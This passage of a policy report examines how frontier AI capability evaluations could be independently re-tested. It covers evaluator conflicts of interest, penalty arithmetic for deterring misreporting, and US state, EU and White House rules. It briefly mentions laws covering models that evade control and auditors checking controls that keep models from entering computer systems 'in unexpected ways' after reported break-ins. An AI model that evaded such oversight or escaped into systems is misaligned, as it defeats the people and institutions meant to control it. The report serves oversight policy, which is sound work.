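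AEF-1 also bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but it doesn't bar a rival developer from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. Nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

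Even a complete disclosure form would not remove the pressure to keep future access. It also would not settle the broader objection in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) that the same wealthy people often invest in AI companies and fund the charities that support evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks whether the public would trust an environmental monitor with similar links to BP and Shell. The question is fair, but it doesn't show that the links have changed any finding.

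The usual defence of current arrangements is that few people are qualified. Many of those who know how to test a frontier model have worked at an AI company or have friends at one, and a ban on such ties would exclude some of the best evaluators. This is a reasonable argument against strict bans, but a poor one against disclosure, which excludes nobody. Because qualified people are scarce, some conflicts of interest will probably remain for years, which makes the choice of evaluator and the checks on its work more important.

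### Other ways to choose and fund evaluators

Each of these proposals changes a different part of the developer's influence:

| Proposal | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment by a public body | The public body | The developer or a common fund | Needs several qualified evaluators for each risk |
| Pooled industry levy | The developer, unless combined with assignment | A fund that all developers pay into | The developer may still control access |
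| Accreditation | The developer, from an approved list | Usually the developer | Approved evaluators may compete by being lenient |
| Licensed verification organisations | The developer, from licence holders | Usually the developer | The same, unless the licensing body checks their work |
| Random re-tests by a government institute | The institute does the work itself | Taxpayers | Needs access, skilled staff and freedom from political pressure |

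Assigning evaluators is closest to what happened in Gujarat, but Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and more of them wanted to join the new system than it could use. AI has far fewer specialists. If only two organisations can seriously test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, choosing between them at random won't make much difference, and both will know they are likely to evaluate the same developer again. A public body could still help by making the developer accept an evaluator it wouldn't have chosen.

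Under a levy, an evaluator's income would no longer depend on satisfying one developer. The $1 billion that Anthropic expects to invest alongside Accenture would come to $200 million a year if spread evenly over the five years, which is 20 times the annual budget of the US government's testing centre. The industry can evidently afford a levy. It would be harder to create a body that can collect the money and decide who gets it without giving the largest contributors control.

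Accreditation does more to ensure that evaluators are competent than that they are independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the White House's September accord with AI companies does not define who may carry out its independent assessments or what independence requires. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent reviews of assessors' work. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from such rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

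In Gujarat, the regulator had certified the auditors who filed false reports, so accreditation alone isn't enough. Licensing private verification organisations could fail in the same way if developers chose which licensed organisation evaluated them and nobody tested its findings.

Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation with stronger enforcement. They want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the nonprofit that has overseen auditors of American public companies since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The new body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They also want standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. Several of the paper's authors work for evaluators, so they have a stake in the new market but also experience of its problems.

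The financial model is also limited because public companies in the United States still generally choose and pay their own auditors. Three former heads of the US securities regulator testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress left this out of the 2002 law. A body overseeing AI evaluators would therefore do more if it could also assign evaluators to developers, or order someone to repeat a sample of the evaluators' tests.

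### How large would the penalty need to be?

Suppose a government institute re-tests a random share *q* of the results that developers report, and each re-test of a deliberate misreport exposes it with probability *d*. A developer that gains *G* from misreporting and faces a penalty *P* if caught will expect to lose by it only if

q × d × P > G, or P > G / (q × d).

If the institute re-tests 10% of results and catches half of the misreports it re-tests, the penalty must exceed

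G / (0.1 × 0.5) = 20G.

So if hiding a dangerous result let a company avoid a delay that would cost it $100 million, the penalty would have to be more than $2 billion. The table shows the required ratio of penalty to gain under other assumptions.

| Share of results re-tested | Re-test catches 25% of misreports | Catches 50% | Catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 40 | 22 |
| 10% | 40 | 20 | 11 |
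| 20%, as in Gujarat | 20 | 10 | 5.6 |
| 100% | 4 | 2 | 1.1 |

The calculation assumes that the developer knows the odds, can't predict which results the institute will pick, and cares only about its average gain or loss. It also assumes that the developer keeps the gain even if caught, that the government will impose the penalty, and that the developer can pay it. If the developer lost the gain when caught, the penalty would need to be a little over 19 times the gain instead of 20. Lost customers and staff count as part of the penalty, so the fine could be smaller.

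False alarms raise the required penalty. Honest results also differ between runs, and a re-test with another harness may give a higher score without anyone having lied. If a re-test wrongly flags an honest result with probability *f*, honesty carries a risk as well, and the condition becomes

P > G / [q × (d − f)].

With *f* at 10%, the penalty in the main example rises from 20 to 25 times the gain. An honest developer would then expect to lose 0.1 × 0.1 × 25G, or a quarter of what a dishonest one could gain. A government would be unwise to fine a company that much just because two scores disagreed. The institute would first have to check transcripts and internal messages for evidence that the company knew its report was wrong.

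Raising *q* would be easier than collecting enormous fines. Gujarat's regulator oversees about 20,000 factories, but only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, so an institute could re-test every "not dangerous" result close to a threshold and a random sample of the rest. A penalty just over twice the gain from misreporting would then be enough to deter it near the threshold, if the re-tests still caught half of the misreports.

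*d* depends on how the institute runs the re-test. When a developer has deliberately used a weak harness, *d* would be close to zero if the institute copied that harness and higher if the institute used its own.

The same reasoning applies to outside evaluators. Their gain from a lenient report is continued access or income, and their penalty could be the loss of accreditation. In Gujarat, the gap in pay between the most and least accurate auditors was only 17,500 rupees per audit, much less than the average fee. That may have been enough because the factory could no longer hire or fire the auditor, so the auditor had less to gain from a false report. Changing who chooses the evaluator lowers *G*, so a smaller penalty can be enough.

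None of this deters honest mistakes, because a developer that makes one doesn't know its result is wrong. The threat of a penalty may make developers check their work more carefully, but it could also make them publish less. Re-tests can still find honest mistakes, but if they catch them at the same rate as misreports, re-testing a random 10% of results would miss 95% of the mistakes.

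## What does the law require, from whom and by when?

None of the three American states with laws on advanced AI requires anyone to re-run a developer's dangerous capability evaluation or to test the same claim independently. California and New York make developers publish their results, and Illinois will add a yearly audit of whether they follow their own procedures. The White House has relied on voluntary promises. In the European Union, the AI Office can test a model itself, and the code of practice calls for developers to bring in outside evaluators.

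| Instrument | What it requires | From when | Who receives the result | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Disclosure | January 2026 | The public | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Disclosure | January 1, 2027 | The public | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Disclosure and a yearly audit of procedure | January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 | The public and two state offices, with redactions | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
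| EU AI Act | Self-assessment; the AI Office may run its own tests | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | The AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice | Independent tests, with two exceptions | August 2025, for companies that sign | The AI Office | None of its own, but the Act's fines still apply |
| White House accord | An outside audit of safety controls | Auditors hired by December 31, 2026 | A committee of the company's board | None |
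| Executive Order 14409 | Government tests of cyber capabilities, for developers that take part | June 2026 | Federal agencies | None, because participation is voluntary |

### What California and New York make developers publish

The state laws share most of their definitions. They cover companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and put most of the duties on those with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

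The laws address "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Helping a human hacker apparently doesn't count. Speeding up AI research isn't on the list either, so the threshold that METR and Anthropic disagreed about may matter under these laws mainly because Anthropic put it in its own framework.

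SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer could meet the last requirement by stating that no outside evaluators did. A system card is enough if it contains this information. The law doesn't require the developer to disclose the harness, the token budget or the other details that a reader would need to interpret a low score.

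Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that describes their approach to using third parties to assess risk. This can turn a voluntary promise in the framework into a legal duty. OpenAI's framework had no explicit general commitment to replication in 2025, so there would have been none to enforce. The rule also gives companies a reason to write vaguely. A developer can drop a promise by changing its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

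SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A developer that hid a high virology score would probably break this rule, but one that reported a low score because it gave the model too few tokens probably wouldn't, unless it knew the score understated the model's ability.

New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) is very similar to California's law. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the state's law and can write regulations, including further reporting or publication requirements. It could plausibly demand the kind of detail in the STREAM checklist, but the law's wording doesn't clearly let it order a test.

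Both states also require developers to submit summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. The summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services in California and to the new office in New York, and the public can't request them. Officials will therefore learn something about unreleased models, but only what the developer chooses to include.

The fines are small next to what a company could gain by hiding a dangerous result. California's legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. If someone re-tested 10% of results and caught half of the misreports, a $1 million fine would deter a developer only if it stood to gain less than

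0.1 × 0.5 × $1 million = $50,000.

A developer caught making a false report would also face bad publicity. But these laws don't assign anyone to re-run the tests, so an employee would most likely be the one to expose a false report. California and Illinois both protect employees who report violations.

### Does the Illinois audit reach the capability results?

The law mostly does not require anyone to re-run developers' dangerous capability evaluations. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the first state to require yearly outside audits of large AI developers. The bill had passed the state House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a shift from self-reporting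 to verification. That is accurate for compliance, which the auditor verifies, but the auditor does not verify what the model can do.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer complied with Section 10, which covers safety frameworks and public reports. The auditor must state whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess its internal controls. Section 10 doesn't require the auditor to run the model, repeat a test or judge whether a score supports the developer's conclusion. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) also reads the audit as covering compliance with the section on frameworks.

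The audit covers the results indirectly. Section 10 requires developers to publish a summary of their results and bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor would presumably compare the summary with the company's records. If a developer published a score of 12% and its records showed 30%, the audit should catch the discrepancy. But a developer that measured 12% with a broken test harness could still pass.

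The narrower reading of the audit requirement seems more likely, because the duty to hire an auditor appears in Section 10. But Section 17 lets a developer follow an equivalent federal law instead of the Act if that law requires outside audits of the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks". Someone could argue from this that legislators meant the Illinois audit to cover the assessments themselves.

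The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. The Act doesn't mention access to the model. The developer can make the auditor read documents on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking, which would make it hard to check thousands of transcripts.

To limit conflicts of interest, the Act bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the findings. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as factories in Gujarat did under the old system. The Act also doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether Anthropic could hire a business partner such as Accenture as its auditor.

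Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. They can ask for access to the report itself, but the developer may redact that too, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. State officials may therefore see a conclusion without the most important evidence, as readers of METR's November assessment did.

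### The European Union's code and the AI Office's powers

The EU AI Act covers more models than the state laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the state laws' threshold. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to document the work, so developers are still assessing their own models.

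The code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, adds an outside check. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act, or they can show this by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed that summer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. The code makes an exception for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model whose risks were acceptable. It makes another when a company can't find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The company must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

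Both exceptions are reasonable, but they leave a lot to the developer. The comparison with an earlier model relies partly on lightweight benchmarks, which the developer runs itself and on which the new model must not score noticeably higher. If the developer elicits the new model's abilities poorly, the model may look no more capable than the old one, and the developer could then skip the outside test that might have exposed the mistake. The exception for failed searches could often apply in biology, where few organisations can do the work. The developer must still explain its reasoning in a report to the AI Office, which can challenge it.

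The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself under Article 92. It may do this when the developer's documents aren't enough to judge whether the company has complied, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts and request access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses access risks a fine. The article doesn't limit the Office to new tests, so it could repeat the developer's own. If it finds a serious risk, the Commission can require the company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

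Developers have had duties under these rules since August 2, 2025, but they have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market before that date. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on August 2, 2026. In late 2026 that power is four months old, so it is too early to tell how often the Office will test a model or whether it has the staff to do this well.

The EU's fines could at least matter to a large company. For a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue, a 3% fine is $1.2 billion. With the same odds of detection as before, that fine would deter misreporting worth up to $60 million.

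The public sees less of what developers report under EU law than under California law. California requires public reports, while similar disclosures under the EU AI Act go directly to regulators, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The EU code asks companies to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

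### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The two-page document describes four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that oversees all of this.

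The accord therefore calls for an audit of controls, not a check of any particular result. An evaluator could go further and, for example, re-run a company's virology test or build a harder one to find out whether its monitoring of biological capabilities works. But an auditor who only read documents and interviewed staff could also meet the commitment. Desai rightly warns that customers might mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. That risk also applies to the accredited AI assessments that firms like hers sell.

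The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House announced several after a meeting with the companies. They are in Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- **By December 31, 2026**, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls.
- **By January 31, 2027**, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

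The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before the standards are due, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House statement, which describes controls that monitor alignment and keep models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways". That emphasis is understandable after the summer's break-ins, but it is unclear how much attention the auditors will give to tests for biological weapons.

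The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

### Executive Order 14409

The executive order from June 2026 comes closer to an independent test, although only for cyberattacks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how it works. National security agencies develop classified benchmarks and a classified threshold. A model that meets the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access to such a model before they release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

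Government testers chose these benchmarks, so the results don't depend on the developer's harness or choice of tasks. But the public can't see the threshold, and a developer can decline to take part. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standards and decides which models meet them. The Federation, a science policy nonprofit, argues that this leaves nobody outside the process with the expertise to catch errors. It proposes giving the assessments to federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

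### Bills in Congress

On the day Trump signed the accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, tried to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which would have made safety reviews mandatory. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that he asked the Senate to approve it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected. The Senate never voted on the bill, so its failure is weak evidence of how many senators would have supported it. Warner said he would keep trying.

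Other senators had been working on a broader bill. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. By late September their talks had stalled, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election.

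Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were also pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). A bill they introduced in September 2025 would have set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy and barred companies from releasing advanced models without taking part. That would have been much closer to compulsory independent testing than any of the state laws.

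Federal action could also weaken the existing rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the California and New York laws could be prime targets of an earlier executive order, which directed agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard". If Congress overrode state laws before 2028, Illinois's first audits might never take place.

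### Should re-testing be compulsory?

The administration's main argument against new rules is that cooperation works better. When the White House presented the accord, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The argument has some merit, since developers have let outsiders work inside their offices without any law requiring it, and a willing company may explain things that an inspector would have to discover at a hostile one. But cooperation lasts only as long as it suits the people involved, as AISI found when it lost early access to Mythos 5.1.

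Supporters of compulsory checks want public decisions to rest on evidence that someone other than the developer can verify. The Federation of American Scientists wants the same for assessments under the executive order, but would keep them voluntary. Warner, Hawley and Blumenthal have gone further and proposed legal duties. The strongest reason for a duty is that developers who expect an unwelcome result are the most likely to decline a voluntary test.

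Cost is a more practical objection. Desai warns that assessments too expensive for smaller developers will leave gaps in the market, and California's legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies. This is a good reason to exempt small firms, as the state laws already do for most duties, but a weaker reason to exempt the rest. Brundage and colleagues put the minimum cost of an audit with re-runs at $1 million, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold.

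AISI's early caution about the science points to good arguments against writing particular tests into a statute. Developers could train their models to suit the named tests, and the tests could become too easy within months. A law that made a passing score the condition for release would also make a false pass more damaging, because the company could point to the government's approval. These arguments don't apply to a legal right of access that lets the evaluator choose the test, as Article 92 does in the EU.

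The risk of leaks is a reason to have a government institute with secure facilities run compulsory tests. In the United States, that institute would need far more money than the current testing centre has, and enough independence to publish a result that the White House disliked.

Some developers support legislation. Anthropic supported SB 53, and OpenAI has endorsed the framework that the three state laws share as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. OpenAI calls this approach "reverse federalism". Developers would benefit from having one set of rules instead of fifty. They also have less to fear from a standard based on disclosure, which mostly requires them to publish documents they were already producing, than from one that lets a regulator choose the test.
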